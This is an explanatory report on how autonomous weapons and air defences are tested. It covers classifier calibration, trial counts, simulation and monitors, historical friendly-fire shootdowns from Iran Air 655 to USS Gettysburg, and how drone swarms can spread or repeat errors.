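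Scores that are well calibrated in a test may be badly calibrated in battle. Suppose the test images contained as many tanks as lorries. A score of 0.9 then means the image is nine times as likely to show a tank as a lorry. On a road where lorries outnumber tanks by 100 to 1, the odds of a tank are 9 to 100, so an object with the same score has about an 8 per cent chance of being a tank. Engineers can correct the score if they know the local ratio of tanks to lorries, but in a war they may have to guess it.

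A change in scenery can also cause errors. Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on summer images that behaves differently once the leaves change colour. It can be confident and wrong because nothing in its training showed that the cues it relied on would disappear. They cite 2019 work by Ovadia and colleagues in which models' estimates of their own uncertainty became less reliable as the data became less like the training data. A drone most needs a safeguard in unfamiliar conditions, but a minimum confidence score is least effective there.

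Hand-written rules also fail when conditions change, for instance if an enemy introduces a missile slower than the minimum speed in the rule. But that failure is easier to foresee, because engineers can compare the new missile's speed with that minimum.

The manual's main safeguard is an independent set of test data that developers never see. It has to include conditions that were missing from the training data, such as different weather or terrain. Testers measure precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, which is the share of real targets that the system finds. In the Iraq example, recall was 100 per cent and precision 69 per cent. An average across all conditions can hide the fact that a classifier does well in sunshine and badly in snow, so testers also need separate results for each condition.

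Technical measures may not correspond directly to how a system performs in operation, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. For example, a more accurate classifier is of little use if it takes so long to run that a drone has flown past the vehicle before the classifier finishes.

The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the Pentagon considered the methods for testing them immature. It therefore leaves out flight policies learned by trial and error and language models that plan missions, both of which could run a swarm.

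### How many tests are enough?

Suppose that a system goes through 300 trials without firing at a friendly aircraft. It might be very safe, or the testers might have been lucky. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails in 1 per cent of trials, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and it is smaller still if the failure rate is higher. So 300 trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. In general, *n* trials without a failure give the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

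| Clean trials | Failure rate is below | False alarms this would still allow in 41,000 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 410 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 41 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4.1 |

Testers would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the rate used in the Iraq example. If one trial fails, they would need about 47,000 in total.

These trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Flying the same aircraft past the same radar 300 times on a clear afternoon provides little evidence of how the system performs with other aircraft or in bad weather. If 300 drones with the same software look at the same lorry, they may all make the same mistake, so they don't count as 300 trials. A software update also weakens earlier evidence, unless engineers can show that it left the relevant functions unchanged.

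The numbers in real missile defence tests are much smaller. In 2015 and 2016, Patriot interceptors hit all nine targets in a series of flight tests, though one target needed a second shot, according to DOT&E's *Patriot*. DOT&E is the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Nine successes in nine attempts show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 28 per cent. (The 3/*n* rule gives 33 per cent, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

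Those tests also provide almost no evidence about false engagements. Eight of the nine targets were missiles, and the ninth was an aircraft that Patriot was supposed to shoot down. Testers have to fly many friendly aircraft past Patriot to learn whether it would fire on them. DOT&E had already recommended testing Patriot in large exercises with many types of aircraft, but as of 2016 the Army had not done so.

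Engineers could test engagement criteria without launching an interceptor. They could run a battery with firing disabled while friendly aircraft fly as normal, and count how often the software mistakes one for a missile. At the rate of flights over Iraq in 2003, 30,000 sorties would take about 22 days. A peacetime count would miss some of the most dangerous cases, however, such as damaged aircraft returning from battle.

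### Simulation, live tests, proofs and monitors

No single method can test an autonomous system well enough, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Methods that cover many situations rely on simplifying assumptions. The most realistic tests are slow and expensive, so they cover few situations.

Simulation can cover the most scenarios. According to the guidebook, fast computers can run software through trillions of them, so 30,000 trials are easy. But the results apply only to the simulated system. If the simulated radar never briefly merges two aircraft into one track, no number of runs will show how the software reacts when a real radar does.

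Live tests use real radars, weather and crews, so they expose problems that nobody thought to simulate. They can also show whether the simulation is accurate. For example, testers could fly 20 of the simulated scenarios and compare the real tracks with the simulated ones. But live tests cannot replace simulation. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible".

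The Department of Defense guidebook therefore recommends starting with large batches of cheap tests on single components, such as a camera and its target recognition software. These show roughly where the component begins to fail. Testers can then spend their few live tests near that boundary, because they learn little from cases that the system will obviously pass or fail. Testing near the boundary is a good way to find faults, but it does not measure how often the system fails in normal use. The 3/*n* rule needs a sample that resembles normal use, so testers have to report the two kinds of test separately.

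Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program or design always has a certain property. Engineers might prove that the software never sends a launch command while weapons hold is in force, or never selects a target whose reported position is outside the permitted area. The proof covers every possible input in the mathematical model, including ones that would never come up in 30,000 trials. It does not show that the reported position is correct. Engineers also cannot prove that a camera will always recognise a lorry, because nobody can mathematically define every image that shows one.

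A run-time monitor checks the system while it is in use. Grosvenor and colleagues describe an arrangement called Simplex, in which a simple, verified program takes over when a more capable but less predictable one approaches the limits of safe operation. On a drone, such a monitor could block an attack outside the permitted area or after a time limit. It cannot independently check whether the vehicle in view is a tank unless it has its own sensor or method, because a monitor that relies on the same camera image and classifier will repeat the classifier's mistakes.

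People can also find hazards by studying how a system's parts and operators are supposed to work together. The guidebook describes a team that did this for an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the aircraft had passed the required safety reviews but before its test flights. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear procedures for passing control between the person and the software, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of these hazards might never have shown up in tests of the neural network alone.

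### What test offices have found

Software updates need new tests because they can make parts of a system worse, as happened with Patriot. DOT&E reported that one version performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. The next version sent too many IFF queries in tests, and its IFF performance was worse than the previous version had demonstrated. The Army corrected the software and planned to check the fix in later tests. In ground tests with mostly simulated targets, that version also sometimes failed to classify targets properly or chose the wrong interceptor.

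The Army also postponed a flight test of that version against an anti-radiation missile until 2021 because it had no suitable target. Thirteen years after the Iraq war, it still did not have enough flight data on a type of missile that Patriot's software had confused with a friendly aircraft.

Developers also changed the radar and fire control software of THAAD, an American defence against ballistic missiles, in response to real attacks. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of its annual report for 2025, said the updates "should undergo appropriate operational testing". Combat can reveal faults that testers missed, and these should be corrected quickly, but a correction can also introduce a new fault, as Patriot's updates did.

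Missile defence testers still lack some of the simulations they need. According to the same chapter, testers had no independently accredited model of Patriot for tests of the wider missile defence network, and enemies were developing missiles faster than testers could develop targets and models to represent them. Flight tests often served to demonstrate a new capability and were not designed to be realistic.

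Poor simulations have undermined tests of the Army's new radar for Patriot interceptors. DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)* found a 2023 trial inadequate for judging the radar's effectiveness because the simulation tools were too immature. The Army assessed three prototypes again between July and December 2024 and got useful results against aircraft and cruise missiles. But the simulation was not validly accredited, so the assessment gave no insight into how well the radar works against tactical ballistic missiles or survives anti-radiation missiles, according to DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)*. The Army still planned to send two specially configured radars to Guam in fiscal year 2027, after more testing.

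Combat records could fill some of these gaps. The US Missile Defense Agency studied how its systems performed in real attacks and used the results to improve software and choose features for future tests. Patriot has been used in Ukraine for years, but DOT&E had no access to the US Army's performance data from there. Those data would mainly show how Patriot handles Russian missiles. To estimate the risk to friendly aircraft, testers would also need records of all the friendly flights that Patriot tracked and correctly left alone.

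There is less public evidence on weapons that use machine learning. The Pentagon's guidebook and manual explain how to test them but give no error rates for weapons in use. The manual calls for checks after a weapon enters service, including ways to detect when incoming data no longer resemble the training data, conditions that trigger new tests, and the ability to return to an earlier version of the software. These requirements are sensible, but an earlier version may be no better if the enemy or the weather has changed.

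Testing also requires staff and equipment. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, another chapter of the 2025 report, said that the Army had no fighter aircraft of its own for testing how well air defences track and identify targets. It also called for realistic simulated ranges for autonomous systems and more staff who can analyse data and measure the risks of AI.

Instead, the office shrank after an order from the defence secretary. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that some processes became simpler, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some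 programmes.

The Pentagon plans to revise its test policies by the end of 2026. In a separate review, GAO had recommended repeated testing throughout development using digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a system. Digital twins could make testing each software update much quicker, but testers would first have to show that the twins behave like the real weapon.

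## Why have air and missile defences hit the wrong target or missed the right one?

Testers rarely fly friendly aircraft past a defence to see whether it would fire on them, so most public knowledge about defences firing on the wrong target comes from investigations of real incidents. In most cases the military that fired also ran an investigation, and it often kept part of the findings secret.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655 (1988)

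On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship used the Aegis air-defence system, which had seen little combat by then.

The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and *Stark* never fired back. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

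Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide what the aircraft was, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew first labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then picked up an IFF code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, but the airliner was not sending that code. The IFF equipment picked up codes from aircraft in a set area, which the operator had to move by hand to follow a target. The operator had first set that area over Bandar Abbas, so the code could have come from another aircraft there.

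The airliner was climbing, but one crew member then reported that it was descending, and three others believed the same. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. The airliner was about nine miles away and above 13,000 feet at that point. The crew also thought it was flying at the speed of a fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

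Aegis had recorded the altitude correctly. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and wrote that the system had worked as designed and collected accurate data. He noted that nobody had ever claimed that Aegis could identify an aircraft's type. But its large screen did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and officers had to look back and forth between displays. Crowe recommended putting the most important data on the large screen.

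Crowe held Iran mainly responsible, for starting the gun battle and letting an airliner fly into it. He thought the mistakes of the ship's crew had probably not changed the outcome, because an attacker could also send a civilian code or fly in a civilian air corridor. This is a reasonable defence of Rogers, who could not rule out an attack. It also means that the airliner could have done almost nothing to show it was harmless except answer the ship's radio warnings, which its pilots never did.

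A person decided to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the investigators faulted one officer for not checking information he passed to Rogers. But Crowe found no culpable conduct on board, and the defence secretary withdrew a censure that an earlier reviewer had issued.

### The clock error at Dhahran (1991)

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery covering the area was switched on but never fired. In a 1992 report, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) traced the failure to a rounding error.

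Patriot's clock counted time in tenths of a second from the moment the crew started the system. To predict where a missile would appear next, the software converted this count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. A computer works in binary, where 0.1 is an endless fraction, much as one third is in decimal. Patriot's computer had room for only 24 binary digits, so it cut the fraction short:

stored value = 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

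error per tick = 0.1 − 0.0999999046 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

In 100 hours, the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times:

total error = 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A third of a second matters because a Scud travels so fast. GAO calculated how far the clock error would move the small area where Patriot looks for its target's next reflection:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Shift in the search area |
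|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.027 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.069 seconds | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.165 seconds | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.343 seconds | 687 metres |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. GAO estimated that Patriot would lose its target after about 20 hours of continuous running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Its radar searched the wrong part of the sky, so the battery never formed a track it could engage.

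The prediction depends on the time between two radar detections, which is still right if both times are wrong by the same amount. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not others. Patriot was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled out.

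No operator could have corrected this during the attack, because there was no track to approve or reject, but people did have chances to prevent it beforehand. Israel had warned the US Army two weeks earlier that Patriot became less accurate after eight hours of continuous use. The Army's Patriot office assumed that American crews did not run the system for that long, because Patriot's designers had expected batteries to move often. The office wrote a correction within days, but the new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. It also warned crews against "very long" running times, but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the error in about a minute.

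Dhahran was probably not Patriot's only failure in that war. The military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent, but GAO later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reworded copy of a 2004 news story.

### The British Tornado (March 2003)

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot had the opposite problem and fired at friendly aircraft. Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at the prescribed speed and height. As it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A nearby Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that such a missile was coming straight towards them.

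The Patriot crew sent the Tornado an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing the pilot and navigator. They had followed their rules of engagement, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. The inquiry named eight contributing factors, including Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the Tornado's IFF.

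The British board found Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles much too broad. They covered many kinds from around the world, when the board thought they should have covered only the threats known to exist in Iraq. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, suggests that the criteria were broad because the Army sends Patriot to many countries and wants it to recognise whatever it meets. Narrower criteria would have made Patriot safer for the Tornado, but Patriot could then have missed a missile that intelligence services did not know Iraq had.

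The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. Ground crew had tested it before the flight, but the investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The cockpit gave no warning of this kind of failure, so the crew did not know they needed to follow the procedure for returning to base without IFF.

As McCarthy points out, the Patriot battery depended on a single means of identifying the jet, which failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had no data link and reached battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would not have helped if the jet's transponder had lost all power, so the lack of a data link may have mattered more. With a link, someone who had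 a wider picture of the airspace could have recognised a Tornado on its way home.

The crew could also have waited, and the board thought Patriot would probably then have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and waiting would have been a bad choice if the target had really been a missile.

US Central Command, which ran the war, put more emphasis on the Tornado. It said the transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the jet, and it found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because some transponders will fail in any large air campaign and a defence has to cope with friendly aircraft that do not reply.

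### The American F/A-18 (April 2003)

After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby. The software could select a target, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile near Karbala, in central Iraq. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference for the false track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker picked up an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, and the interceptor destroyed the jet and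 killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The new procedure made this mistake easy. Normally, firing a missile takes a separate step after the launcher is made ready, but with the software in automatic mode, making the launcher ready was the last step before firing.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. Two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile. Each mistaken identification made the others seem more reliable, and the command centre then ordered two interceptors to be launched.

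The accounts of the order may be compatible. In the passage of the summary that NBC News Clone reproduces, the command centre ordered a battery "to launch status", and two missiles followed. The passage also mentions a violation of the procedures for obtaining that status. "Launch status" could be what Hawley calls "ready". If so, the Post may have described an order to fire when the director meant the battery to prepare.

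The accounts of what the radars detected are harder to reconcile. According to Hawley, the track was false from the start and the jet was "in the wrong place at the wrong time". Central Command said the batteries had detected the jet itself, but it never explained how a jet could look like a much faster missile, which makes Hawley's version more plausible. Crews had also seen false missile tracks elsewhere in the war, according to a CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database. If interference caused this false track, it could have affected both batteries, and their agreement would have been weak evidence that a missile existed.

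The accounts also differ on punishment. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, while a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both can be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation. Hawley considered the reprimand unfair, and the timing supports him, because White's father said the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. That left very little time to recognise the mistake and abort.

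### What the Defense Science Board blamed

The Defense Science Board examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The board warned that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes, but identified three shortfalls.

1. **Identification.** The board was puzzled that nobody had found the support to fix the encrypted IFF mode, whose faults were known from training exercises.
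2. **Shared information.** Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft could not reliably exchange data or work out when they were tracking the same object.
3. **Patriot's design and operation.** The software, displays and largely automatic procedures were a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft.

To fix the third shortfall, the board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" approach and crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises, as Hawley reports in an earlier paper (*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, 2007).

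More operator control might have saved White, because the software fired on an order meant only to prepare for firing. More control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down already had control and chose to fire. That crew needed better information, so the first two shortfalls matter as much as the third.

The Army had also received earlier warnings about the software. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified its targets. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the findings were never incorporated into crew training or procedures. Crews therefore continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

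### Ukraine International 752 (2020)

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a counterattack, but it had left its airspace open to civilian flights.

In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's air accident investigators said that the crew of a Tor, a short-range air defence vehicle, had moved it without properly realigning its direction system. Its bearings were wrong by about 105 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport appeared on its radar to be approaching the city from the south-west.

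The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. Procedures required the operator to wait for someone else's approval. Instead, the operator fired one missile and, about half a minute later, a second. The operator, not the software, decided to fire, and the approval rule failed to protect the airliner because the operator could fire without approval.

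Canada, which lost many citizens and residents in the attack, did not accept this account as complete. A Canadian government team reported in June 2021 that it found no evidence of a premeditated attack. It blamed senior Iranian officials as well as the missile crew, and said Iran had not adequately explained the mistakes. A month earlier, an Ontario judge had ruled that the attack was intentional, but Iran did not defend that case, so nobody challenged the families' evidence. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice in 2023.

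A 105-degree error is plausible and would explain why the aircraft appeared to come from the wrong direction, but not why the operator fired without permission or why Iran left its airspace open. Almost all the detailed evidence about the missile crew comes from Iran, which had an obvious interest in presenting the shootdown as one unit's mistake.

### USS Gettysburg (2024)

In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets while protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen had launched drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night, after American strikes on Yemen. *Gettysburg* had Aegis, like *Vincennes*, and its crew mistook the returning F/A-18s for Houthi cruise missiles.

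The first crew ejected just before the missile hit their jet, and both survived. The second crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile launch and turn towards them. It passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet and fell into the sea, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Task & Purpose reported that the ship also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

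The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. The sailors on duty did not know it was faulty that night, so they did not know that a friendly jet might look unidentified. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also become unreliable, and had been down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The ship fired shortly before 11:30 p.m. (The times are in UTC, three hours behind local time.)

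*Gettysburg* had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having technical problems. The ship's crew thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed on the carrier. They labelled the two F/A-18s "unknown", according to an Air Force Times report on the Navy's investigation.

*Gettysburg* was responsible for the whole group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. The ship had rejoined the carrier three days earlier and had not taken part in planning that day's strikes. The captain told investigators he was surprised when commanders reassigned returning strike aircraft to defend the ships, and he had raised his concern with his superiors.

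People outside the ship noticed the mistake almost at once. The strike group's lawyer saw friendly markings on what the crew had labelled a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But the officer supervising the battle did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The two launches were about a minute apart, so a faster order would probably not have saved the first jet, but it might have prevented the second launch.

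The investigators held the captain responsible and called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", given all the information available to him. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. The investigators also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The fleet's commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and an unpractised group.

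After the incident, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives. Officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, but *Gettysburg* is the only one publicly known to have shot down a friendly jet there. The IFF fault, though dangerous, was therefore probably not enough to cause a shootdown by itself. Other crews may have had a working data link, better information about friendly flights or more luck.

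### Two friendly-fire losses in 2026

Two friendly-fire incidents in the 2026 Iran war may look like further failures of missile defence, but the evidence points to aircraft.

On 2 March, the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Central Command first said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake, without saying whether the missiles came from the ground or from aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the case, who said a day later that investigators suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested heat-seeking missiles with small warheads had hit the jets from behind.

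Later reports have not settled the question. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites US Congressional Research Service data that list the three losses as friendly fire, which is true in either case. In December, the Associated Press still attributed them to Kuwaiti air defences (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). "Air defences" can include fighters, so this wording is not evidence that a ground-based system fired.

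On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile launches. Two days later, Central Command made a preliminary assessment that the cause was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot survived, and a full investigation is under way. It is not yet clear whether anything hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). No published report has so far linked the loss to an automated missile defence.

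The Pentagon said on 6 December that it would call these incidents "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire", so anyone searching for later cases will need both terms.

### Comparing the causes

Most of the missile defence cases had more than one cause.

| Case | Bad criteria | Bad data | Confusion over mode | Human misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Iran Air 655** | Unidentified aircraft counted as hostile | IFF code probably from another aircraft | None reported | Crew thought a climbing airliner was descending |
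| **Dhahran** | None reported | Clock error moved the search area | None reported | Army did not say how long was too long |
| **Tornado** | Anti-radiation missile profile too broad | No IFF reply and little outside information | None reported | Crew trusted the classification and fired early |
| **F/A-18 in Iraq** | None reported | False missile track | "Ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode | Operators treated matching reports as confirmation |
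| **Ukraine International 752** | None reported | Bearings wrong by about 105 degrees | None reported | Operator fired without approval |
| **USS *Gettysburg*** | None published | Faulty IFF and unreliable data link | None reported | Captain fired despite signs that the jets were friendly |

The table depends on what investigators looked for and what governments released. The Navy redacted parts of the *Gettysburg* report, for example, so an empty cell does not prove that the ship's criteria were sound. Whether an error counts as bad data or misjudgement is also a matter of interpretation. The Tor's wrong bearings were bad data for the operator who fired, but they came from a mistake in setting up the vehicle.

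Neither automation nor human error alone explains these shootdowns. In four of the five, a person decided to fire. In the fifth, the loss of the F/A-18 in Iraq, software in automatic mode fired the shot after a person gave an order. But the people who decided were often relying on a machine's classification or a faulty reading. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have had no reason to fire if the system had not shown them an anti-radiation missile.

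These cases cannot show whether people prevent more false engagements than they cause, because public investigations rarely cover operators who correctly refuse to fire. A comparison would require armed forces to publish how often crews overrule the software and how often they are right to do so.

Several crews also treated silence as a sign of danger. The airliner in 1988 did not answer the radio, the Tornado did not answer IFF, and the jets near *Gettysburg* looked unidentified. Silence is useful evidence only if a friendly aircraft would probably have answered. Suppose that 99 per cent of friendly aircraft reply to an IFF query and no missile does. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the target is a missile rather than a friendly aircraft by 100. If a fault means that only half of friendly aircraft appear to reply, a missing reply only doubles those odds. The crew of *Gettysburg*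 could not allow for this, because nobody had told them that the IFF was faulty.

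## How can a drone swarm go wrong?

Drones in a swarm can make any mistake that a single drone can. Because they constantly exchange reports, they can also reinforce one another's errors, as the Patriot units did before shooting down the F/A-18 over Iraq.

### Lost and delayed links

When a link fails, a swarm can split into groups that reach separate agreements, like the two pairs of drones that settled on photograph times 12 seconds apart. If the drones are dividing up jobs, two groups may do the same job.

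A late correction can be more dangerous if it doesn't reach every drone. Suppose one drone reports a lorry as a tank, flies closer, detects the mistake and withdraws the report. Any drone that received the first message but not the second still has a tank on its list, and has no data showing that the entry is wrong.

The group also can't tell whether a silent drone has crashed or only flown behind a hill. Like the auction described earlier, the design in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) relies on a time limit, which applies to each drone's regular "heartbeat" signal. The group may give away the jobs of working drones if the limit is too short, or leave a crashed drone's jobs undone if it is too long.

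*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) tested expiring claims in simulations where drones had to form a picture without a coordinator, while messages were lost and some drones failed without warning. The drones succeeded in 95 per cent of 240 runs under the hardest conditions, and could repair the picture after losing half the swarm. Methods in which claims never expired did far worse.

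Drones can also disrupt their own links by communicating too much. Swarmer's drones overloaded their networks in early missions in Ukraine, according to Straight Arrow News, but the public reports don't explain how this affected the missions. Sending less data would reduce the load, but each drone would then have less information about the others.

### False information

A mistaken report can seem more certain as drones pass it on. Suppose a tank is three times as likely as a lorry to produce the picture a drone has taken. If tanks and lorries are equally common in the area, there is a 75 per cent chance that the picture shows a tank. The drone reports this to two neighbours, and both send the report back. If the first drone counts their messages as two new sightings, it multiplies the odds by three twice more, to 27 to 1, and calculates a 96 per cent chance of a tank, even though the group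 still has only one picture. Labelling each report with its original source prevents this double counting, but makes the messages longer.

Researchers have tested how groups cope with false reports, mostly using small ground robots. They call a robot "Byzantine" if it doesn't behave as intended, whether because of a fault or an attack.

In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020) simulated 20 robots that had to estimate how much of a tiled floor was white. The floor was 75 per cent white, but the Byzantine robots always reported zero. When the robots used the averaging rule described earlier, a single Byzantine robot typically added more than 10 percentage points to the others' error. Ignoring the highest and lowest reports helped, but the error rose quickly when there were more than three Byzantine robots.

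*Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a later experiment with 24 real robots, up to nine of them Byzantine, on a floor that was 25 per cent white. Each robot had to spend tokens to submit a report and earned tokens back only if the report was close enough to the group's estimate, so the Byzantine robots eventually ran out. Even with nine Byzantine robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, while a plain average of one report from each robot would have been off by about 9. The token system made agreement slower, and the researchers ran each setting only five times with real robots.

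In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) set a task closer to recognising a target. Twelve real robots with cameras had to find which of three landmarks carried a "valuable" tag and agree on its colour. In 160 of the 200 trials, between one and four robots attacked by reporting the wrong landmark, staying silent, doing both or blocking the others' view. The group rejected every false proposal from the attackers. The researchers also ran 400 longer simulations with four attackers, the most the method can tolerate in theory. In five of these, the attackers gained more than 60 per cent of the tokens, because a fault in just one other robot can be enough to give them the advantage.

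These results are encouraging, but the robots had plenty of time. In the longer simulations, the first agreement took an average of six minutes, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 3.6 kilometres. The methods also rely on most robots being roughly right. *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors* (2022) points out that earlier studies assumed that at least some robots were accurate. A swarm whose drones all run the same faulty software does not meet that assumption.

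### Identical errors

Suppose five drones look at a lorry, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a tank. The group accepts the majority's answer. If the drones make their errors independently, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The three terms are for the cases where exactly three, four or five drones are wrong. The majority is wrong about 0.9 per cent of the time, less than a tenth as often as a single drone.

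But if the drones all run the same model and view the lorry in the same light from nearly the same angle, whatever fools one will probably fool the others. Their votes then add almost no information, and the false-alarm rate stays near 10 per cent. Between these extremes, the result depends on how many false alarms have a cause that fools all five drones at once:

| Share of each drone's false alarms with a common cause | How often the majority is wrong |
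|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| One in ten | 1.6% |
| Half | 5.1% |
| All | 10% |

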